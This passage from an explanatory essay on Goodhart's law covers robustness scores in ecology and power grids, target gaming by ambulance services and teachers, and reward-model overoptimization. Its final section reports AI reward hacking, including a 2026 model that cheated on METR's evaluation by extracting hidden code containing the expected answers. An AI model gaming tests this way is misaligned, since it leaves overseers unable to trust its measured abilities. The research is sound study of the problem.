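| 21 | 0.3485 | 6,808 | 11 |
| 25 | 0.3509 | 10,268 | 11 |

All the redesigned grids had far fewer unsolved cases, which may be the most serious failures, but the grid with the highest score had 55% more violations than the original. Huang and colleagues point out that violations fell as a share of the combinations they tested, because a grid with more lines has more combinations of three. But if each line is as likely to fail as before, the extra combinations give the grid more ways to run into problems.

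Huang and colleagues acknowledge that new lines would probably help wherever the program put them. A fairer test would compare each design with a grid given the same number of new lines by some other method. Their best evidence for the score comes from a 500-bus model in which the program built nothing and only changed how much power each generator supplied. The score rose from 0.213 to 0.222, and the grid better withstood the loss of critical components. On a 2,000-bus model, the program added no lines and did not raise the score.

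### How many parts a network has

As in the prawn example, the score also depends on how finely an analyst divides the network. In the proofs they published in 2026, Wei and Zhou give α for a network of N parts that all send equal flows to one another:

α = ln(N/(N − 1)) / ln(N(N − 1))

For nine countries that trade equally, α is 0.03 and the score is 0.10. If the analyst groups them into three regions of three and counts only trade between regions, α rises to 0.23 and the score to 0.34, even though the trade itself has not changed.

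Engineers face a similar choice when several generators share a bus, because they can count them as one or separately. Huang, Davis and Poor (2023), in *An Extended Model for Ecological Robustness to Capture Power System Resilience*, found that the same grid scored higher when they counted each generator separately. Counting them separately is reasonable if they can fail one at a time, but generators that all depend on one gas pipeline offer less protection and still get the same score.

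They also had to choose which flow to measure. Real power does useful work, while reactive power helps hold up the voltage. When they compared several ways of running the 24-bus grid, only the reactive-power score matched how well the grid withstood failures. On a simplified model of the British grid, the real-power score again did not match. Most violations involved voltage, so there is good reason to prefer the reactive-power score. However, the 2021 redesigns had maximized the real-power score, and the evidence for the reactive-power score comes from the same simulations that suggested it, so it still needs to be tested on other grids.

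### An argument for several kinds of money

Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) extended the ecological measure to economies in *Quantifying economic sustainability*, assuming that the same laws of growth and development apply to both. They compared large banks to the big fish that carry most of the carbon from prawns to alligators. When the banks faced collapse in 2008, the US government had to rescue them because so much money flowed through them.

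Bernard Lietaer, who had worked at Belgium's central bank, then joined Ulanowicz and others in arguing that a single national currency makes exchange easy but leaves people little to fall back on if the banks that create most of it stop lending. They called this reliance on one currency a monoculture and blamed it for financial instability. As a remedy, they proposed complementary currencies, which circulate alongside national money.

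Businesses in Switzerland's WIR network have extended credit to one another in the network's own currency since 1934. The economist James Stodder found that they use it more when the economy is weak, which is how a reserve should behave. But WIR accounts for well under 1% of the Swiss economy, so it can't show that a country with several large currencies would have fewer crises.

The rest of the case is mostly analogy. Goerner and colleagues' economic examples, such as the mortgage crisis and the effect of Walmart on small towns, illustrate the idea without testing it. It is also unclear whether a single currency makes a network too efficient in Ulanowicz's sense. The number of currencies affects α only if the analyst treats each currency as a separate part of the network. Otherwise, if three firms each pay the other two equal amounts, α is 0.23 whether they use one currency or three. A common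 currency may even increase the reserve, because it lets everyone pay everyone else.

### A forest planned around expected fires

A designer who maximizes a network's robustness score is still maximizing a single variable. The score discourages extremes of efficiency and reserve, but the designer can still sacrifice whatever it leaves out, such as the amount of food that arrives. Even an objective that includes the main known danger can produce a fragile design. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle showed this in the late 1990s with a theory that doesn't draw on Ulanowicz's work. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses its title phrase for systems that withstand the shocks their designers expected but are very sensitive to unexpected shocks and design flaws.

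Their main example is a model forest:

1. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, and each site holds one tree or none.
2. A single spark lands somewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring trees.
3. The yield is the share of sites that still have a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places the spark might land.
4. The forester knows how likely a spark is at each site, and plants trees one at a time wherever the next tree raises the expected yield most.

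If the forester plants at random instead, the yield rises until trees fill about 59% of the sites. Beyond that, most of the trees join into one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy it. A planned forest can be much denser because the empty sites form firebreaks around compact patches of trees, with smaller patches where sparks are more common. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 this way.

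A simpler forest, with invented numbers, shows the drawback of this arrangement. Suppose the western and eastern halves have 60 trees each, 90% of sparks land in the west, and the forester can build only enough firebreaks for eight patches. The best plan, with six patches of 10 trees in the west and two of 30 in the east, loses an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 trees per spark. Eight equal patches would lose 15. But if the weather changes and 90% of sparks land in the east, the first plan loses an average of 28 trees, while the equal patches still lose 15. If the eastern firebreak also had a gap, one spark could burn all 60 trees there.

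In this example, tuning the forest gives the smaller average loss as long as the chance of such a reversal is below about 19%. But the forester may be unable to estimate that chance from past fires, just as the farmer may be unable to judge the risk from ten good harvests.

Carlson and Doyle also wanted to explain power laws, patterns in which very large events are much more common than a bell curve would predict, but this part of their theory is weaker. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found that each doubling of fire size reduces the number of fires at least that large by about 65% in the model, but by only about 29% in records of real fires. *Re-inventing Willis*, a review of how scientists have rediscovered ways to produce power laws, objects that Carlson and Doyle's generalized model produces a power law only because they assume three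 others. The fragility doesn't depend on a power law, since the forest of eight patches is fragile without one.

### The price of a margin

Newman and colleagues also estimated how much yield the model forest would lose if it were made safer. They changed the forester's goal so that large losses counted for more than their share of trees, which led to smaller patches where sparks were rare. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate aversion to large losses and to 0.888 with a stronger one, but the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They conjectured that the smaller patches would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks. They noted that safety could reduce yield considerably more in other models.

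The 24-bus grid gives a rougher estimate. Adding eight lines increased the number of connections by about a fifth. With three components removed, the expanded grid had a third fewer violations than the original and 12 unsolved cases instead of 148. Huang and colleagues assumed that all lines cost the same, so these figures don't show whether the protection would be worth the price to a real power company.

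In supply chains, the reserve is often a stockpile. After the 2011 earthquake disrupted its suppliers, Toyota asked them to keep several months' stock of computer chips. This meant higher storage costs and a risk that the chips would become obsolete. When a chip shortage hit the car industry in early 2021, Toyota kept most of its factories running while several rivals cut production. But the shortage continued, and COVID-19 outbreaks closed suppliers in Southeast Asia. That September, Toyota cut its planned worldwide output by 40%.

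## How Bateson's argument differs from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, the best-known warnings about managing by numbers, hold that a number becomes a worse guide once people use it to control or judge something. The carmakers that ran out of chips in 2021 had a different problem. They may have known exactly how many chips they had, but they kept too few in reserve. The two problems are easy to confuse because both can result from maximizing one quantity.

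### Money, crime figures and degrees

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in 1971, when Britain adopted a new approach to controlling money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described the results as troublesome and at times unhappy. Economists had found that the money supply moved fairly regularly with incomes and interest rates, and officials hoped to use this relationship to guide policy, but it broke down. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart wrote that the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse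 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose people spend £4 a year for every £1 in their bank accounts, so £100 billion of deposits goes with £400 billion of spending. The central bank wants to reduce spending to £360 billion, so it limits deposits to £90 billion. If customers move the other £10 billion to lenders outside the limit and spend as before, the central bank meets its deposit target, but spending stays at £400 billion, which is now £4.44 for every £1 of deposits.

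In the mid-1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise this figure by not recording complaints, which corrupted only the indicator. They could also raise it by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed, which corrupted the justice process as well. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

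The version of Goodhart's law people usually quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) had put it almost the same way. Strathern's example was the upper second, a good but not outstanding class of degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any of them. Her wording is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned relationships between economic statistics, but it leaves out Campbell's point about damage to the work being measured.

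### Four ways for a proxy to fail

People now use "Goodhart's law" to describe several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which often occur together. In each, someone pursues a goal, G, by using a measurable quantity, M, as a proxy for it.

**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose that true value and error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance, and that the errors average zero. True value then accounts for half the variance in scores, so we should expect it to account for half of any unusually high score:

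expected G above its mean = (variance of G / variance of M) × (M above its mean) = ½ × 4 = 2

If an item scores 4 above the mean, its true value is therefore likely to be only about 2 above the mean. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value would be 1 above the mean.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and notes that this failure is the easiest to correct because one can allow for the error in advance. But halving every score to allow for it doesn't change their order, so the highest score is still the best choice, and the person choosing is disappointed but not harmed.

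That reassurance depends on how often extreme errors occur. If true values run from 0 to 10 and one score in a hundred contains a typing error that adds up to 1,000, the highest score in a long list will almost certainly be a typing error, and the item behind it will probably be about average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, higher scores at the top of the range are associated with lower true values.

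In the **extremal** form, the proxy tracks the goal over the range where people have observed both, but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Predictions of storm damage based on these readings would be good in ordinary weather but poor in a hurricane.

In a causal failure, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, wind records may correctly show where a windmill would produce the most power, but a large group of windmills slows the wind. This can happen even if the builder fully understood the effect.

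In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, other people respond to the proxy for their own reasons. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Campbell's law falls mostly in this category.

### Ambulances and answer sheets

England's ambulance services provide unusually good figures on how a target changes behaviour. From 2002 the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each ambulance trust, the public body that ran the service in an area. Chief executives whose trusts got zero stars risked losing their jobs. The hardest requirement was to reach 75% of category A calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. This target was older than the ratings, but trusts had faced little penalty for missing it.

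England's target was for ambulances to reach 75% of category A calls, the most urgent, within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 trusts met it in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. The worst trust's figure rose from 42% to 68%. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and only one trust reached 75% of them that quickly in any of those years. Wales had the same target for category A but not England's star ratings. Its service kept missing the target, and the government lowered it to 65% and then 60%.

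Some of the reported improvement in England was not real. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites an official study that found "corrected" response times in a third of trusts. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly from minute to minute. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late responses as meeting the target. Trusts also had some freedom over which calls to count, since category A's share of emergency calls ranged from less than 10% to more than 50% across trusts. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the gain was real. The contrast with Wales suggests that the ratings had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from faster ambulances and how much from altered records.

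In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) developed a way to estimate how often teachers and administrators in Chicago tampered with a measure by changing pupils' answers on standardized tests. They looked for odd patterns, such as the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets, and for jumps in scores that didn't last. If a class starts the year at a level of 4.0 and learns a normal year's worth, it should reach 5.0, but a teacher who alters the answers may raise the result to 6.0. A year later, after another normal year and an honest test, the class scores 6.0 again and seems to have learned nothing.

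Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They were able to check their method in 2002, when the city retested some classes under close supervision. Classes the method had flagged lost much of their gain, while classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept most of theirs.

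The estimate covers only falsified answers. Campbell thought that spending the year drilling pupils on likely questions, which breaks no rule, could also make scores less informative and teaching worse.

### A faulty gauge and an open throttle

Bevan and Hood describe government by targets as a form of homeostatic control, in which someone specifies a result, monitors it and feeds back any difference from the target. The governor on a steam engine works similarly, and it can fail in two ways. Its weights may respond to the wrong speed, which corresponds to Goodhart's and Campbell's concern that a measure can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. The weights may also respond correctly when the throttle is already fully open, so the engine can't take in more steam when the load increases. This corresponds to Bateson's concern that a system can lose its room to adjust.

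An ambulance service can have the problem Bateson described even when its records are accurate. Suppose it has ten vehicles, which it uses for emergencies and for taking patients to routine hospital appointments. On ordinary days it needs up to three for emergencies, but every few years a train crash or large fire requires seven. With three vehicles on routine trips, it has enough for both situations. If it takes on as many routine trips as it can without affecting ordinary days, seven vehicles are busy and three are free. Every trip helps a patient, the service counts each one correctly, and its emergency response times stay the same on ordinary days, but it is four vehicles short when a train crashes.

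The routine trips do this harm only if crews can't interrupt them. If every crew could safely drop off its passengers and leave at once, the service would have lost almost nothing. A fixed fishing quota is similarly hard to cut when towns depend on the catch, even if the boats report it accurately.

In the opposite case, a clerk changes a recorded response time from 8 minutes 30 seconds to 7 minutes 55. The record is now false, but the clerk hasn't moved a vehicle or committed a crew, so the service can respond to a train crash as well as before. If managers later believe the record and cut the number of ambulances, their decision, not the false entry alone, will reduce flexibility.

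Gaming a target can even protect flexibility. Soviet planners tended to base a factory's next target on its last result, which gave managers a reason to hold back output. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". By holding back, the director misled the planners about what the factory could do, but also kept spare capacity for a bad year.

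Goodhart's law therefore applies only when there is a gap between the measure and the goal, though the two may match at first, as with the windmills. If a measure matched the goal in every state the system could reach, including those that people create by pursuing the measure, maximizing one would maximize the other. Bateson's argument applies even without such a gap, as long as the variables are linked and have limits.

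The warning signs differ too. An inspector can often catch a failing measure by comparing it with a source that nobody has a reason to distort. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients in accident and emergency departments spent less than four hours there, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Recounting the ambulance service's routine trips wouldn't expose the problem, because the first count was right. The inspector would have to find out how many vehicles could be free within a few minutes, perhaps by staging a drill. Ulanowicz's measure of reserve wouldn't help, since it doesn't count routes that carry no traffic.

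To counter gaming, Campbell recommended outside evaluators and hoped that using several imperfect indicators together would help. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a measurement system nobody has a reason to game will probably have little effect, so governments that want results should build in checks against gaming from the start. Bateson's remedy is to keep the variable away from its limit and protect the flexibility this leaves. Keeping more ambulances free would give a clerk fewer late responses to hide but wouldn't stop the clerk from altering times, and auditing those times wouldn't free an ambulance for the train crash.

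Replacing a maximum with an acceptable range, as Ashby's account of goals might suggest, does not prevent gaming either. The ambulance target was already a threshold, and the false entries clustered right beside it. Jacob and Levitt also warn that sharp cut-offs are especially likely to encourage cheating.

### Where the arguments overlap

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law and Bateson's claim about optima can describe the same event. For example, the benefit of the invented nutrient peaks at a dose of 5. Someone who has tried only smaller doses may treat the dose as a proxy for the benefit and then take 8. Manheim and Garrabrant would say that the proxy had left the range where it worked, and Bateson would say that the dose had passed its optimum. Either way, testing a wider range of doses would solve the problem. The two ideas overlap only on harm from excess, not on rigidity.

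Both arguments also apply when a target omits something and people take resources from the omitted part until it fails. A parliamentary committee found that one English hospital had met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The measure was faulty because it omitted follow-up care, and it is equally true that the hospital pushed that care past a limit of tolerance, beyond which nobody could repair the damage.

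Other hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This improved the hospitals' figures but tied up ambulances that could have answered new calls. By gaming their own measure, the hospitals used up the ambulance service's flexibility. Bevan and Hood say the practice may have delayed help for seriously ill people, but they don't estimate how often.

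### Can either argument absorb the other?

A defender of Goodhart's law could say that the service with seven vehicles on routine trips made an ordinary measurement mistake. Its goal was to help patients over many years, including the victims of rare disasters, and the number of trips was only a proxy that left out flexibility, among other things. This is the economist's argument about completing the objective, and it applies to any loss of flexibility that people would regret. Heylighen also treats the two problems as one. He connects Goodhart's and Campbell's laws with Ashby's account of goals, and argues that a single simple measure must leave out many constraints when so many variables interact.

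But Bateson's account of linked variables explains why flexibility shrinks, which calling it an omitted variable doesn't do. His account also predicts when the loss will be large, small or absent. The mechanism he describes operates even when nobody has made a mistake. The household with the largest mortgage it can afford may have weighed the drawbacks carefully and may never regret the choice. It hasn't confused a proxy with its goal, but it still has less room to change.

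Bateson's argument can also explain Goodhart's law, because a measure is informative only while it is free to vary. If half of all students get at least an upper second, learning whether a particular student did provides one bit of information. If 90% do, it provides about 0.47 bits on average, and if everyone does, it provides none. A university that raises every student to that level has fixed a variable that employers used to tell students apart. Goodhart's own case is partly similar, since a central bank that holds the money supply steady gives up flexibility, in Bateson's sense, and can no longer learn much from the supply's movements.

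Bateson's argument explains some failures of measurement well, but not the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. An employer who hires the applicant with the highest test score should expect to be somewhat disappointed, even though neither the applicant nor the firm has become less able to change. Bateson's argument doesn't explain the clerk's false entry either. A loss of flexibility can always count as a Goodhart failure if the goal is broad enough to include flexibility, but the two arguments describe different mechanisms, and either can operate without the other.

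The difference matters when repairing a target, because a target that is harder to game can still leave a system without spare capacity. England later shortened the standard for its most urgent ambulance calls from eight minutes to seven. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the clock now stops when the right kind of vehicle arrives, which makes it harder for a service to score well without helping the patient. But a service could meet the new standard honestly on every ordinary day and still have no ambulance to spare for a train crash.

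## What happens when learning systems overoptimize a proxy

It is unclear how much of the reported improvement in England's ambulance times was real. Researchers who train AI systems can test Goodhart's law more cleanly, because they can reward a system for raising a proxy, measure the true goal separately throughout, and see when the two diverge.

### A stand-in for human judgement

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it is only a proxy for their judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements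 instead of relying on the reward model's score alone.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of overoptimization. A language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model picked the answer it scored highest. It picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, but from 100 it picked a wrong answer about a tornado, which it scored nearly four times as high.

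### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that a system which fully optimizes an incomplete proxy drives everything the proxy omits to its minimum. They made these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- All the attributes compete for the same limited resources.
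- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The system improves the proxy as far as possible and settles in one state.

When a system has finished optimizing the proxy, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, which would increase the proxy.

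Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and user well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table adds invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
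|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, and the total rises from 16 to 20. After that, each gain in the proxy lowers the total. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy and reduces variety and well-being by a combined 2, much as the last few fish added to a quota reduce safety the most.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If a rule kept variety and well-being at 4 or more, the website would end with a total of 19.7, well above its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value will fall below any level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough and if any sufficiently large change to the world is impossible or undesirable. They also describe cases in which optimizing the proxy helps, such as when the system leaves the omitted attributes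 unchanged, or when it wastes no resources and works slowly enough for people to keep updating its proxy.

This theorem is the closest mathematical counterpart to Bateson's account of how a loss of flexibility spreads. In both, pushing some variables to their limits affects others that share a constraint with them. The omitted attributes end up at their lower limits, where Bateson would have called them uptight. Both effects depend on the shared constraint. If the website could offer variety without losing revenue or engagement, optimizing for those two would not push variety down.

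But the theorem assumes that more of every attribute is always better, so the harm it describes comes from trade-offs and not from excess. Bateson denied that more is always better for anything in biology.

The theorem also requires the proxy to omit at least one attribute. A proxy that counted all four attributes equally would bring each of them to 5, which is the best possible result, and the theorem would not apply. Bateson's argument would still apply, because the squares would add up to exactly 100, so the website would have nothing in reserve and couldn't raise one attribute without lowering another.

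Finally, the theorem describes how much of each attribute remains but doesn't address how easily that amount can change. Nothing in the model prevents the website from returning to 5 for each attribute once someone corrects the proxy, whereas Bateson's argument depends on variables that are hard to move back.

### Finding the peak

The theorem doesn't predict how far a real system can go before the true goal starts to suffer. Gao and colleagues set out to measure this. They needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

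They optimized the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, as with the riddle. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They compared amounts of optimization by measuring how far the model's answers had moved from their starting distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model starts out equally likely to give any of 1,024 answers and ends up equally likely to give any of 64 of them, the divergence is log(1,024/64), or about 2.77. Each halving of the options adds log 2, or about 0.69. In this special case the divergence measures lost variety, much like counting the patterns still open to Bateson's telephone exchange. In general, though, it measures distance from the starting distribution, which doesn't show how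 much variety remains.

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the divergence and R for the gain in the average gold score. They found that these curves fitted their results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β how quickly further optimization erodes it.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. The gain peaks there at α²/4β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers would bring d to 3 and reduce the gain to 0.75.

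For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at the peak is β times d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the peak's distance. The formula gives an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubted that it holds very close to the start.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting. Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. The larger of two language models gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

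Normally distributed random error can't explain the fall in the gold score, since it would slow the rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, a proxy trained only on short and medium-length answers might learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

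The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. It scored an answer about potholes higher than "A sponge" on the riddle. The experiment leaves out the gap between such labels and what people really want. Gao, posting as leogao, wrote in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that this gap may be most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal.

### More data and larger models

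Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge. The problem therefore remains without an explicit proxy, because the comparisons are still limited.

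In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train proxies from 600 to 300,000, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, the 500-fold increase in data across this range would raise the gain in gold score by only about 40%. The safe divergence grows with log M, so it would roughly double.

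For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted the data almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit on the gain, which levels off but doesn't fall when there is too much optimization for the amount of data. They haven't yet tested the result with human preferences or full training of a language model.

The effect of a language model's size is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable systems often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. It also cites a comparison of direct methods in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. More capability can help a system find flaws in its proxy, but it doesn't always make the result worse.

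### Rare errors and enormous scores

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. The penalty grows with the KL divergence from that behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether such a penalty works can depend on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

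If the distribution of errors is heavy-tailed, very large errors are rare, but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs in one answer in a million. A model that raises that rate to one in 100 gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.08. A model that produces errors above a million in one answer in 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. The penalty is tiny, and nearly all the answers are exactly as good as before.

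With light-tailed errors, this strategy requires far too much divergence. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving one answer in 100 an error above 1,000 requires a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when a proxy reward has heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while its answers are no more useful than at the start. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, loosening the penalty to allow more optimization makes true quality rise without limit.

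El-Mhamdi and Hoang also trace the outcome to the tails of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Kwa and colleagues' worst case is an example of the weak form, since quality ends where it began. The website that starts with a total of 16 and ends with 14.1 is an example of the strong form.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two publicly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. A model that used the best text they found once in every 100 answers would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.

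These results are reassuring about heavy tails but don't explain why gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments. If reward models generally have light-tailed errors, the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is the case in practice.

### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy as hard as possible eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, random reward. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on the worlds and blends they chose, and it is not an estimate for commercial AI systems.

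Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a system controls two quantities, x and y, which both start at zero. The proxy is x + y and the true goal is 2x − 0.5y. The fastest way to improve the proxy is to raise both equally. If x can't exceed 1, the system reaches x = 1 and y = 1, where the true value is 1.5. From there it can improve the proxy only by raising y, and by y = 3 the true value has fallen to 0.5. If instead y can't exceed 1, the system keeps raising x, and by x = 3 the true value is 5.5. Whether further improving the proxy helps or harms the true goal therefore depends on which limit the system reaches first.

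Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping training before the system overoptimizes the proxy. The designer needs an upper bound on θ, the angle between the proxy and the true goal when both are drawn as arrows. Training stops when the proxy's improvement per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example, the angle is 59 degrees, so the threshold is 1.21. The proxy improves at a rate of 1.41 until the system meets a limit and at a rate of 1 afterward, so the rule stops training at x = 1 and y = 1.

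This prevents the fall from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also prevents the rise from 1.5 to 5.5, because the rule can't distinguish between the two cases. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

Machine-learning researchers have long used early stopping to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They usually set some examples aside, test the model on them regularly, and stop training when its performance on them begins to decline. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher in the field, treats overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training examples as the proxy. Gao and colleagues make the same connection.

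Sohl-Dickstein suggests that schools, markets and governments could borrow such remedies. This is difficult because the remedies rely on a good measure of the real goal. A researcher can easily set examples aside and use them to measure that goal quite well. A school has no equivalent way to check whether its pupils are learning broadly useful skills, so it can't easily tell when to stop pursuing test scores.

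Making a model more powerful can also remove the harm. In a small demonstration, Sohl-Dickstein fitted models to ten data points. A model with ten parameters could match the points only by swinging wildly between them, while one with 10,000 parameters matched them and stayed smooth. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to try this with institutions by simply making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

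### Models that exploit their rewards and tests

Recent work often calls it reward hacking when a system finds an unintended way to score well. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that researchers rewarded for surface features of its answers. The model learned to avoid committing itself. The share of its answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, and a score meant to expose such behaviour was just as easy to game. The test had only 84 questions, but the paper also proves that never committing is the best policy under any reward of this kind that does not penalise it.

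*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that larger models and a better-designed reward each reduced reward hacking. The best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward and clean data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from 10 to 20. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but brings smaller gains each time.

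In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy actively, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that models can now do this. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

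| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
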